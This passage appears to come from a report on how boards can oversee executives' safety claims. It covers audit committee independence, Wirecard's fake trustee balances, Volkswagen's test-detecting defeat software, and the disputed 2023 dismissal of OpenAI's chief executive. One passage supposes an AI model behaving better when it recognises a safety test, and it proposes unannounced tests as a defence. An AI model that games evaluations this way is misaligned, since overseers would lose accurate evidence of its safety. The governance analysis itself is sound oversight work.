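Formally independent directors can also be less independent than they seem. Since Sarbanes-Oxley, a listed US company's employees may not serve on its audit committee, but the chief executive's friends may. CPA Practice Advisor (2014), a trade publication, describes a study of about 2,000 US companies in *The Accounting Review*. In almost 40% of them, some audit committee members had social ties to the chief executive, for example through a club or a charity's board. On those committees, nearly half the members had such ties on average.

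Ties to the auditor may do less harm. Christensen, Omer and colleagues found that audit quality improved when a former partner of the audit firm sat on the company's audit committee, perhaps because the former partner knew what to ask for. These companies were also less likely to dismiss the audit firm, which could be a sign of favouritism.

Chief executives can weaken a board or its committees by influencing who joins them. In *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, Shivdasani and Yermack found that companies appointed fewer independent directors when the chief executive sat on the nominating committee or when there was no such committee. Chief executives may no longer sit on that committee, but they still influence appointments. In *CEO power and the strategic selection of accounting financial experts to the audit committee*, Bedford, Ghannam and colleagues (2023) cite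 interviews in which 73% of directors said that chief executives influence who joins the audit committee.

Bedford and colleagues then measured the effect in 21,039 annual records of US companies from 2006 to 2017. They scored each chief executive's power from factors such as formal position, shareholding, prestige and social ties to the nominating committee. Companies whose chief executives scored in the top quarter were 23% less likely to appoint an accounting expert to the audit committee in a given year than those whose chief executives scored in the bottom quarter. For an average company, that would be a fall from 13% to 10%. The accounting experts on audit committees at companies with powerful chief executives tended to be less experienced, lower in status or socially closer to the chief executive.

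The researchers did not find that experts left companies with domineering chief executives more often or demanded higher pay to join them, which the experts should have done if they were avoiding such executives. Powerful chief executives with weaker experts on the committee were more likely to use their discretion over the accounts to just reach analysts' forecasts. This doesn't prove that a particular chief executive chose weak overseers on purpose, but a board would be wise to keep its chief executive out of the choice of directors who will oversee safety.

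Independence seems to matter more once something has gone wrong. *Voluntary vs. Forced Financial Restatements* (Marciukaityte, Szewczyk and Varma, 2009) found that, among companies that restated their accounts between 1997 and 2002, those with more independent boards and audit committees were more likely to have done so voluntarily than under compulsion. *The retention of directors on the audit committee following an accounting restatement* found that committee members were more likely to keep their seats after a restatement if the chief executive had more influence over the board.

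### What safety oversight lacks

Financial oversight has its failures, but it still gives directors several things they mostly lack when an AI company reports on safety. The table compares US public companies' accounts with safety claims under California's SB 53.

| | Company accounts | AI safety claims |
|---|---|---|
| Common standards | Accounting rules define revenue, losses and other items for every company | Developers largely choose their own tests and decide what counts as a pass |
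| Records kept for audit | Companies keep records that let an auditor trace a figure to invoices, contracts and bank statements | Developers must keep the full text of published documents, but SB 53 sets no similar rule for the test records behind them |
| Licensed outside auditor | An accounting firm registered with the PCAOB must audit the accounts every year | SB 53 does not require an outside audit, and outside testers need no licence |
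| Personal certification | The chief executive and finance chief each certify the company's filings | SB 53 bans false statements by the developer, but no executive has to certify them |

The lack of common standards is the most serious problem, because the rest of the system depends on them. When a finance chief reports a profit, an auditor can recalculate it using rules the company did not write. When a chief executive says that a model "passed its safety review", the company may have chosen the tests, how hard the testers should try and the passing score. It can drop a worrying test and still report a pass, as in the hacking test example. Without an agreed method, there is also nothing quite like a restatement, since nobody can show that the company applied the rules wrongly.

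Records matter because a test result can be hard to reproduce. A bank can confirm a balance months later, but an AI company may have changed the model or its safeguards since the test. If the testers didn't log which version they used and how it answered, an outsider may never be able to establish what they saw. An investigator would then struggle to disprove an executive's claim about the test, and an honest chief executive would have just as much trouble proving it.

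An auditor can lose its licence, and its right of access makes that threat credible. An outside tester who works by agreement with an AI developer may see only what the developer offers, and may hesitate to publish a harsh finding that could end the agreement. Auditors faced a similar conflict when management appointed them.

Personal certification would do the least to uncover a false claim, but it would make one easier to prove. An executive who has signed a statement naming the model, the tests and the results cannot easily say later that a colleague was speaking imprecisely. But like the certificates on company filings, it would cover only what the executive knew.

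Copying these arrangements would not make safety claims fully reliable, or even as reliable as audited accounts. Dyck and colleagues estimate that two-thirds of fraud went undetected in years when accounting rules, company records and licensed auditors were all in place, though personal certification came only in 2002. Financial fraud also leaves more evidence than false safety claims do. A company that invents profits will eventually run short of cash, and the crisis will bring in people who examine its books. But a company that exaggerates the strength of its safeguards may see no ill effects until someone gets past them.

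A board can adopt some of these arrangements without waiting for a law. It can have the tests and pass marks written down before testing begins, require the testers to keep their logs, and ask both the chief executive and the head of testing to sign the results. The directors should hire the outside tester themselves and receive the report directly.

Boards should also change testers from time to time. New auditors at Andersen's former clients found problems that had begun under Andersen, and most of the frauds that companies disclosed themselves came out after a change of management or a crisis. Someone who had no part in the earlier safety claims has less reason to defend them. The board could ask a new head of testing to review what the last one told it.

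## How Wirecard and Volkswagen were found out

Even a new auditor or head of testing depends on the evidence available. Wirecard, a German payments company, satisfied its auditor for years with letters about money that probably did not exist. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the official US emissions test in the laboratory but emitted many times the limit on the road. Both companies were found out after someone obtained evidence that the company did not control.

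### The money in Wirecard's trustee accounts

Wirecard processed card payments for merchants. It said that where it had no licence, partner companies processed payments for merchants it had referred to them. Wirecard counted the merchants' fees as its own revenue and the partners' commission as a cost. According to internal documents obtained by the *Financial Times*, three such partners accounted for more than half of the group's revenue and 95% of one standard measure of its profit in 2016.

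Wirecard had also promised to cover the partners' losses, such as those from reversed payments. According to KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020), the partners supposedly paid most of what they owed Wirecard into accounts run by a trustee, as security for that promise. Wirecard could therefore report large profits even though little of the money reached an account in its own name. By 2020 it claimed to have about €1.9 billion in trustee accounts.

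The main evidence of these balances for 2016 to 2018 was a series of letters from the trustee. Wirecard's auditor, EY, also received the letters. Wirecard had appointed the trustee, and KPMG saw no sign that anyone had assessed the trustee's reliability. The letters still looked like strong evidence because they came from outside the company.

The trustee's letters gave a total for each account but did not list payments. Each quarter, Wirecard's accountants entered the new total in the books as a single sum. KPMG later found that the books matched the balances the trustee had confirmed to EY, which was to be expected because the accountants had copied the figures from the trustee's letters.

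In Germany, a supervisory board oversees the management board that runs the company. Wirecard's supervisory board had EY's assurance that the accounts were sound, and EY repeated it in April 2019. Wirecard told KPMG that the management board took no minutes, so the supervisory board had little chance of learning more from the executives' meetings.

German regulators did not detect the fraud at Wirecard. The Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP) examined companies' accounts first, and BaFin, the financial regulator, could take over if it had substantial doubts about FREP's work. In September 2016, while FREP was examining Wirecard's 2014 accounts, a whistleblower questioned how the company accounted for its payments business. Three months later, FREP found no sign of errors. *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020), by the EU's markets regulator ESMA, faults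 FREP for showing too little scepticism and for not examining the accounts for the next three years. It also finds that FREP and BaFin disagreed about which of them should deal with suspected fraud.

### Investigating the critics

The *Financial Times* began questioning Wirecard's accounts in April 2015. In February 2016, a group called Zatarra published allegations of fraud and money laundering. The next month, BaFin began investigating whether short sellers had manipulated the market.

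BaFin responded similarly in 2019. On 30 January, the newspaper reported that a Wirecard executive in Singapore was suspected of using forged contracts. BaFin opened another market manipulation investigation two days later, and on 18 February it banned short selling of Wirecard's shares for two months. ESMA, which later reviewed the German regulators' work, supported the ban at the time. In April, BaFin filed a criminal complaint against several traders and two journalists.

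BaFin also asked FREP to examine Wirecard's latest half-year accounts. A regulator has reason to investigate short sellers, since they can profit by spreading false rumours. But BaFin's public actions suggested both that short sellers had manipulated the market and that Wirecard's accounts were true, which were separate questions. According to Insurance Journal's *EY and Germany's Finance Minister Blamed for Oversight Failings in Wirecard Collapse* (2021), the short-selling ban lent weight to Wirecard's claim that it was the victim of manipulation.

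Meanwhile, the journalists had checked parts of Wirecard's story without the company's help. They went to partners' offices in Dubai and the Philippines and found that they were tiny or did not exist. In October 2019, they reported on 34 customers named in internal documents about one partner. Eight had closed before the business attributed to them supposedly took place, and another 15 said they had never heard of the partner.

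Wirecard replied that the 34 names were labels for groups of merchants. KPMG asked for a list matching the labels to Wirecard's real customers from 2016 to 2018 but never received one. KPMG did receive a list for 2019 and found 32 of the 33 companies on it in official registers, but this did not show that they had done any business with Wirecard. The journalists could visit an office or phone a customer, but they could not make a bank tell them what was in a client's account.

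### What KPMG could not confirm

Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG in October 2019 to investigate the allegations. KPMG waited months for some documents, and almost all the documents it received were electronic copies that it could not authenticate. Executives repeatedly postponed interviews with important staff. KPMG also asked the management board for a final signed letter about the information the board had provided, but did not get one.

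After six months, KPMG could not say whether Wirecard's 2016–2018 revenues from the partners existed. It had traced €85 million of the partners' payments through statements from Wirecard's own bank. It had only the trustee's letters as evidence that about €1 billion more had gone to the trustee.

KPMG asked for statements from the bank that had held the trustee accounts, but was told that the trustee had ended the relationship in late 2019 and no longer answered Wirecard's requests. An Asian law firm had taken over as trustee, and the money had supposedly moved to two other banks. Copies of those banks' statements did not mention Wirecard.

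In March 2020, KPMG's investigators visited the two banks. An employee at a branch of one said that the bank held the money for Wirecard. EY also gave KPMG scans of letters in which both banks appeared to confirm that they held money for Wirecard. KPMG still wanted the responsible department at each bank to reply directly, so that nobody connected with the accounts could influence the answer. The replies had not arrived when KPMG reported in April, and KPMG attributed the delay to the pandemic.

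KPMG also received more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019, which differed from the partners' statements by at most 0.017%. But the records came from a Wirecard system and the statements from Wirecard's partners. KPMG had not yet compared the records with money received or asked merchants whether the transactions were real, so the match showed only that the two sets of figures were consistent.

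On 28 April, Wirecard (2020) told investors that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence of false accounting. Five days later, Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) said that the partner revenues "have been verified" to the standard of an annual audit, and listed among the evidence the trustee's letters, which KPMG had found insufficient. The April statement resembles a palter because KPMG had not proved forgery, but investors also needed to know that it could not confirm that the money existed. BaFin began investigating Wirecard's statements about KPMG's work the next day, and in June it filed a criminal complaint alleging they were misleading.

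### The banks' answer

On 16 June 2020, during its audit of the 2019 accounts, EY told Wirecard that, according to the banks, the confirmations of €1.9 billion were forgeries. Six days later, Wirecard announced that the money probably did not exist, and on 25 June it filed for insolvency. The next day FREP, which had been waiting for KPMG's results, told Wirecard that it had found errors in the 2018 half-year accounts.

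A German parliamentary inquiry heavily criticised EY for approving the accounts year after year. "EY could and should have noticed the accounting fraud," said Cansel Kiziltepe, a member of the inquiry quoted by Insurance Journal. EY also passed on the banks' answer, which raises the question of why nobody had obtained a reliable one from a bank years earlier.

Forged confirmations would show that somebody intended to deceive, but the banks could not say which executives knew. Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, is on trial in Munich and says that Jan Marsalek, another former executive, deceived him. Marsalek is a fugitive and has not appeared in court, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess in München* (2026). In September 2026, the judges called Braun's claim to be a victim baseless, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*. They have yet to give their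 verdict, which is expected on 14 January 2027, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026).

### How Volkswagen's software recognised the test

To sell a new car in the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Volkswagen applied for certificates for diesel cars that it advertised as clean. According to its plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, each application had to include official test results for nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants. It also had to describe and justify any device that altered how the emissions controls worked.

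In the official emissions test, the car stays on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a published pattern of speeds. The pattern lets regulators compare cars fairly, but it also lets software recognise the test. Volkswagen's software ran the emissions controls properly when it detected the pattern and reduced their effectiveness in ordinary driving. US law calls such software a defeat device unless it has an accepted justification, such as protecting the engine from damage.

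The engineering firm IAV, half-owned by Volkswagen, helped write the software. In its plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, IAV admitted that work on the software began in 2006, after supervisors at Volkswagen realised they could not build a diesel engine that both met the new US limits and attracted enough buyers. The people involved called the software the "acoustic function" or "cycle beating".

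The EPA had already sued Volkswagen over defeat devices in 1974, and the company had settled for $120,000, according to *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). More than thirty years later, emissions certification still depended on a laboratory test that the manufacturer could predict.

### Measuring the cars on the road

The researchers who exposed the gap between Volkswagen's laboratory and road emissions were not looking for cheating. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, knew that diesel cars in Europe polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. It hired engineers at West Virginia University to test some diesels built for the stricter US limits, hoping to show European lawmakers that such cars could stay clean on the road.

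*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports the exhaust emissions of three cars, measured with portable equipment in Californian cities, on highways and up a mountain road. Part of the Los Angeles route followed streets that regulators had used decades earlier to design the official test. California's air regulator also tested two of the cars in its laboratory. The published study did not name the models, but the researchers' later slides did. The table compares the cars' nitrogen oxide emissions with the US limit of 0.043 grams per kilometre.

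| Car | Laboratory test | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 0.5 times the limit | 15 to 35 times |
| Volkswagen Passat | 0.4 times the limit | 5 to 20 times |
| BMW | Not tested | At or below the limit, except on the mountain road (about 10 times) |

The engineers ruled out several innocent explanations. They found no fault codes in any of the cars, and the laboratory results confirmed that the emissions controls could work. During the Passat's laboratory test, the portable equipment gave a slightly lower reading than the laboratory's own instruments (0.015 against 0.018 grams per kilometre), so it was unlikely to be reading too high on the road. The controls work badly when the engine is cold, as it is at the start of the official test. The road tests began with a warm engine, which should have made the cars cleaner.

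The Jetta also had a filter that periodically burned off soot, which raised its emissions by 19% to 97% on the routes where this happened. That increase is far too small to explain emissions of at least 15 times the limit.

Even so, the road tests did not prove that anyone had cheated. Thompson and colleagues suggested that the Passat's catalyst might be too small, or that the car might inject less of the fluid that removes nitrogen oxides, so that drivers could refill it less often. They warned that their conclusions applied only to the three cars tested.

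### California keeps asking

The university published its results in the spring of 2014, and Volkswagen made its admission almost 16 months later. California had reason to pursue the discrepancy because the cars had passed in the state's own laboratory. It also had leverage, because Volkswagen needed new certificates from the state and the EPA for each year's models.

After Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall in December 2014, regulators asked increasingly specific questions and ran more tests of their own, according to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Volkswagen employees offered innocent technical explanations while knowing that the software was the main cause. In August 2015, one employee disobeyed supervisors and told California's regulator that the cars treated emissions differently in the laboratory and on the road. On 3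 September, Volkswagen's engineers admitted to the regulator that the company had used a defeat device.

One of the university's engineers credits California with having "carried the torch" (Thiruvengadam, 2019). The road tests had shown that something was wrong, but a less patient regulator could have accepted the recall and stopped there. Each time the regulators asked a new question, Volkswagen had to give an explanation they could test.

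Internal evidence showed that the false claims were deliberate. IAV admitted that its employees gave one of their managers a detailed summary of the software in 2008. That manager discussed it with a manager at Volkswagen, who approved its use. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by means of false statements. But the supervisors described in its plea agreement ranked below the management board, so the agreement does not establish what the most senior executives knew, and some of the people who handled the false applications could have believed them.

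### Evidence the company did not control

The table sets out what it took to expose each claim.

| | Wirecard | Volkswagen |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | About €1.9 billion was in trustee accounts | The diesel cars met US emissions limits |
| Who could have checked | The auditor, by asking the banks directly | Regulators, or anyone with a car and portable equipment |
| What the check took | A request to each bank | A $69,387 research contract and about three months of tests |
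| How long the claim lasted | Wirecard reported trustee balances from at least 2016 to June 2020 | From the 2009 models to September 2015 |
| Evidence that someone knew | The banks' statement that the confirmations were forged | Internal records, admissions and guilty pleas |

Both checks cost little compared with the harm. Moechel (2026), in *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard*, puts the damage from Wirecard's collapse at about €24 billion. Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US penalties alone, about 62,000 times the value of the university's contract. The claims lasted so long because the people with the power to check them already had evidence that looked independent, not because checking was too expensive.

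Wirecard's trustee was a separate business, and California's regulator tested Volkswagen's cars in its own laboratory. That independence was not enough, because the trustee depended on Wirecard for its appointment and Volkswagen's software controlled how the car behaved on the rollers. An overseer needs to ask who collected the evidence and who could have altered it at any point, including by changing how the product behaved. An outside tester who runs a published test on an AI model could be misled in the same way as California's regulator if the model behaved better when it recognised the test.

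Each weakness suggests a remedy. KPMG wanted to contact each bank's responsible department directly instead of accepting copies or a branch employee's word. Carder and colleagues suggest measuring emissions on the road and using test patterns that are unannounced or change periodically. For the safety review in the earlier example, the board could have an outside tester choose some of the tests without telling the company.

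Neither check required anyone to judge how honest an executive sounded, and neither showed who had known.

### Why famous frauds can mislead

The Wirecard and Volkswagen frauds are well known because they were discovered. Dyck and colleagues estimate that most corporate fraud goes undetected, and nobody can study how the companies that were never caught avoided detection. The two cases show that outside evidence can expose a false claim, but they don't show how often this happens.

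Thiruvengadam writes that "serendipity played a major role" in the emissions study, and two of the three cars the engineers tested happened to be Volkswagens. When the Passat cruised at a steady speed on flat highway, its emissions fell below the limit. If the engineers had tested it only on such roads, they might have reported that it was clean.

The claims were also unusually easy to refute once someone had the right evidence. Wirecard's cash could be checked with the banks said to hold it, and Volkswagen's nitrogen oxide emissions could be compared with a legal limit. False claims with no agreed measure, such as that a company's safeguards are "strong", may go undetected for longer and so be missing from the famous scandals.

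Warning signs look clearer in hindsight. Honest companies also lose documents, change business partners and accuse short sellers of spreading rumours. ESMA's reviewers recognised the danger of hindsight bias and challenged one another about it while judging the German regulators.

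## OpenAI's directors and Sam Altman, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's directors had to judge whether their chief executive was telling them what they needed to know, which is less definite than a bank balance or a car's exhaust emissions. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. The board ran a nonprofit that controlled OpenAI's business, and it owed its duty to the nonprofit's mission of making AI benefit everyone, not to investors.

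Toner gave her first long interview about the dismissal in May 2024. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, quotes her as saying that Altman had for years withheld information, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright to the board. She said he could explain away any single case, but in the end all four directors "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". Altman said the next day that he "very significantly" disagreed with her recollection, according to *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*.

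Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now owns a competitor, sued the company, Altman and Brockman in 2024, claiming they had betrayed its nonprofit mission. Sworn depositions from former directors and executives added to the evidence, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. No court has found that Altman deceived the directors.

### Safety approvals

Two of the allegations concern GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in March 2023. An internal panel called the Deployment Safety Board reviewed new models before release. ("Safety panel" here means this group, not the board of directors.)

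Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, described both episodes in a book about Altman. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's account, Altman said three enhancements to GPT-4 had been approved, but Toner learned that only one had.

If that account is right, Altman's statement was false, and the panel's records should show that, though not what he believed. Toner said in her deposition that the panel's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Elizabeth Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge. With such a loose process, a chief executive might hear that nobody objected to a feature and honestly report that the panel had approved it. He might also announce three approvals without checking, or while knowing that two were missing. To tell these cases apart, the directors needed to know who had told Altman about the approvals, and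 when.

The other GPT-4 allegation is that Altman did not tell the board that Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had tested the unreleased model in India. TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), which also summarises Hagey, reports this omission. A TechCrunch article, *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, describes the test as one of the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal, because the model went into use before the safety panel had reviewed it. Even if the test harmed nobody, it showed that a partner could bypass the review the directors relied on. Whether Altman concealed the test depends on when he learned of it and whether he knew that the review had not happened. He has said in general terms that he disagrees with Toner's recollection, but that does not settle either point.

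Mira Murati testified that when she was OpenAI's chief technology officer, Altman told her the company's lawyers had cleared another model to skip the safety panel. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

Murati had asked Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and by her account, what he said did not match what Altman had told her. To be safe, she made sure that the model went through the panel, according to a Verge article republished by techyes. She found the discrepancy in one conversation because she went to the person whose opinion Altman had reported. That conversation could not establish which man was mistaken, or whether Kwon had told each of them something different.

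According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made the more serious claim at the trial that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. This appears to be the same episode, but Murati's evidence was that the model did go through review. Sutskever, who had reported the episode to the other directors, testified that he did not know whether it had. If Murati is right, her check, rather than the board, protected the model's users. The board heard about the matter only afterwards.

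### ChatGPT and the Startup Fund

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling the board first. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said. Altman does not seem to dispute this, but he says the launch was a low-key research release and he had often talked to the directors about plans to release models. The model behind ChatGPT had been available to software developers for about eight months. Some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000.

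The question is therefore whether the launch was important enough that the directors needed to know about it. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview* concludes that the omission would be serious only if it broke a rule or expectation set by the board, and that nobody has published evidence of such a rule or expectation. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, later testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a launch "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she is not a neutral witness. But if she is right, the directors objected long before they dismissed Altman, so they did not raise the objection only to defend his dismissal.

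The employees' low guesses make it less likely that Altman was hiding something he knew was momentous. His silence was still not good practice, because a board responsible for safety would want to know when the public is about to get a new way to use a model. The directors could have prevented a repeat by listing the kinds of release he had to report in advance, without having to decide what he had been thinking.

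Toner also said that Altman presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI but did not tell the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. OpenAI replied that it had put the fund in his name temporarily because that was the quickest way to set it up, and that he had no personal investment or financial interest in it. He gave up ownership in 2024.

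Both accounts could be true, because a person can legally own a fund without standing to profit from it. The directors would still have had reason to want to know who owned the fund, since ownership affects who controls it and whether a director counts as independent. They did not need Altman to tell them, because the fund's legal documents should have named its owner and would have been a better source than his recollection.

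*An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview* found no public statement in which Altman said that he had no financial interest in OpenAI. The closest was his 2023 reply to a senator who asked if he made a lot of money, "I have no equity in OpenAI." Toner may have been referring to private statements. The evaluation also raises the question of whether the way he shook his head during that answer was a tell, but research on cues does not support relying on such a gesture.

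### The dispute over Toner's seat

In October 2023, Toner co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with that of its rival Anthropic. She alleges that Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board. According to newspaper reports quoted in the evaluation, he told some of them that McCauley wanted Toner to go. When they asked McCauley, she said this was "absolutely false".

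The directors found this contradiction by comparing notes. Altman had spoken to them individually, so none of them could have noticed it alone. If the reports are accurate, this allegation is also the hardest to explain as an honest mistake, because a chief executive is unlikely to confuse which of five colleagues wants another removed. However, he could have read too much into a remark by McCauley. One newspaper's sources said only that he had left "a misleading perception".

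The number of reports adds less evidence than it seems to because, according to the evaluation, the anonymous sources in all of them could be the same two people, Toner and McCauley. McCauley has since discussed the incident under oath. No recording or written message from those conversations has become public, and neither have the directors' notes.

Altman had some support for removing Toner. Sutskever testified that he thought publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and that he had at one point backed her removal. His testimony shows that someone else shared Altman's complaint, though it is not evidence of what McCauley wanted.

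### Sutskever's memo

In a deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever said that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year before it happened. He waited until a series of departures left a board on which most directors were not "obviously friendly" with Altman. In autumn 2023, he shared his concerns with the three directors who did not work at OpenAI: D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether Sutskever had screenshots.

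Sutskever wrote the directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He testified that he believed this at the time and thought the board should dismiss Altman. He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman, which was not yet public when he testified.

Sutskever sent the memo about Altman by disappearing email because he worried that it would leak. He did not send it to the full board, which included Altman. Sutskever said that if Altman had known about the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

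Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. They were better evidence than her recollections would have been, because they preserved what people wrote. But Sutskever also passed on things that Murati had only told him. One passage, about an earlier job of Altman's, was based on Murati's account of what another executive, Brad Lightcap, had told her. OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever whether he had checked it with Lightcap, and he had not. He also had not spoken to Kwon about the safety panel, or to a colleague who had attended some of Altman's meetings with Murati. "It didn't occur to me," he said. "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me."

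The memo suggested the directors might talk to other people at the company, including the researchers Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. Sutskever did not know whether they had. He said he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge, and that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation". He also said he had learned no facts that changed his view.

The weight of 52 pages of examples depends on how someone collected them. Suppose a chief executive makes 2,000 factual statements to colleagues in a year and gets 1% of them wrong through haste or poor memory. A colleague who saved every error would have 20 screenshots, none of them showing a lie. The directors would learn more from messages that the accuser had not chosen, such as everything the chief executive wrote about safety approvals that year. Honest errors should sometimes make things harder for the person who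 makes them, so if nearly all of Altman's errors helped him get his way, carelessness would be a poor explanation.

Gizmodo reports that Toner recalled two executives bringing the board screenshots in October 2023. If they were Sutskever and Murati, as the memo suggests, they were not fully independent sources, because much of what Sutskever reported came from Murati. The outside directors also had some evidence of their own, including the GPT-4 approvals and McCauley's denial. By these accounts, they became suspicious because Altman's statements conflicted with other evidence, not because he seemed shifty.

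### Why the dismissal did not last

The directors told almost nobody in advance except their lawyers. Toner said they were sure Altman would "pull out all the stops" to block them if he found out, according to Business Insider. They had some reason to be careful, because they had only four of the six votes and one change of mind would have left the board tied.

The directors acted in secret and dismissed Altman without hearing his account. Holding back evidence, as in the interview technique described earlier, helps only if the interview takes place. They could have asked him open questions about safety approvals and requested the panel's records without mentioning the memo. His answers would have given them either an innocent explanation to check or a specific false statement to cite.

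The directors also had no public case ready. They announced that Altman had not been consistently candid but gave no example. Murati, whom they had made interim chief executive, pressed them for a fuller justification. This may have been hard to give because publishing the screenshots could have exposed her as their source. Employees who had seen none of the evidence had to choose between a chief executive they knew and directors who mostly worked elsewhere.

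About 700 employees demanded Altman's return, and many threatened to leave. Microsoft made the threat credible by offering jobs to Altman and the whole staff. Many employees also owned shares that would lose value if the company collapsed. Sutskever held $4 billion of vested shares at the time, according to another Verge article republished by techyes, though he testified that he had not worried about losing them.

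The employees' support for Altman is weak evidence that they thought he was honest. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury she signed the letter calling for his return because she feared that the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety, according to a trial report on sarkariforms. Toner said employees backed Altman because they heard that the only alternative was the company's destruction, Silicon UK reports.

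The directors came under pressure too. Executives told them that OpenAI would not survive unless Altman returned. Sutskever recalls Toner answering that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. Robison (2023) reports in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* that Toner accused a company lawyer of trying to intimidate her. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Altman says that he had accepted the decision, that the directors asked him to come back the next morning, and that he almost refused because he was so upset.

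Better evidence might not have kept Altman's dismissal from being reversed. Murati had supplied the screenshots and later testified that Altman was at times deceptive, yet she wanted him to remain chief executive. When he texted her during the crisis to ask if things were moving in a good or bad direction, she replied, "Sam this is very bad," according to Fortune (2026). She testified that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

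Even certainty that a chief executive had lied might not justify removing him if his removal would wreck the company. The directors needed a less damaging response. For example, they could have required the safety panel to report approvals to them directly, or hired investigators while Altman stayed in his job. Either step might have alerted him, but neither would have forced employees to choose a side. Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced, and that he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

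On 21 November, the board agreed to bring Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

### What WilmerHale found and what OpenAI published

Two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, formed a committee to oversee an investigation. The committee hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. The lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors and OpenAI executives. In March 2024, OpenAI announced that the review was complete, returned Altman to the board and published a short summary of the findings.

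WilmerHale found that a "breakdown in trust" between the directors and Altman had led to the dismissal, and that the directors' public announcement accurately described their reasons. The second finding means that the directors acted because they thought Altman was not candid, but it does not mean that WilmerHale agreed with them.

The lawyers also found that the directors had not made the decision because of concerns about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the pace of its AI development, its finances or what it told investors and customers. OpenAI cited this finding in response to Toner's interview, according to Fortune (2024), and said it was disappointed that she kept returning to the subject. Toner had said that Altman gave the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so they could not know how well those processes worked. She had not claimed that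 they thought a product was dangerous. Directors who lack accurate information about safety may have no particular concern because they do not know enough to form one.

WilmerHale criticised how the directors dismissed Altman. It said they had acted quickly and without a full inquiry, and had not warned the people most affected or given Altman a chance to respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

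The lawyers concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Because a board may dismiss a chief executive for conduct that does not require dismissal, both findings could be true whether Altman had been candid throughout or had misled the directors in ways that a different board could choose to tolerate.

OpenAI did not publish WilmerHale's report. The summary does not name the people interviewed or go through the allegations, so readers cannot learn from it how many GPT-4 enhancements the safety panel had approved, what Altman told the directors, or what he knew. The investigators probably had the documents to answer at least the first question. In *The Economist*, Toner and McCauley criticised OpenAI for giving few specifics and for withholding the report even from employees. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview*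 replies that companies rarely publish such reports, and that the directors had given equally few details when they dismissed Altman.

The committee expressed full confidence in Altman after hearing the evidence, which is some evidence that he had been candid. Taylor and Summers had reputations to protect, and Toner and McCauley had been among those who asked them to join the board. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence, but that he was too far removed from the investigation to judge it. But the new directors had just seen a dismissal nearly destroy the company, which gave them a strong reason to avoid another. Their confidence shows that they thought Altman should run OpenAI, but it is weaker evidence that he had been candid.

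A board that commissions such a review could ask the investigators to determine, for each allegation, what the executive said or left out, whether it was accurate and complete, and what the executive knew at the time. It could publish the findings with names and trade secrets removed, so employees and regulators would not have to infer them from a vote of confidence.

### Evidence under oath

The public learned more details from the lawsuit than from the investigation. Witnesses had to answer follow-up questions from a hostile lawyer and could be prosecuted for lying, though each had a stake in how the events were portrayed.

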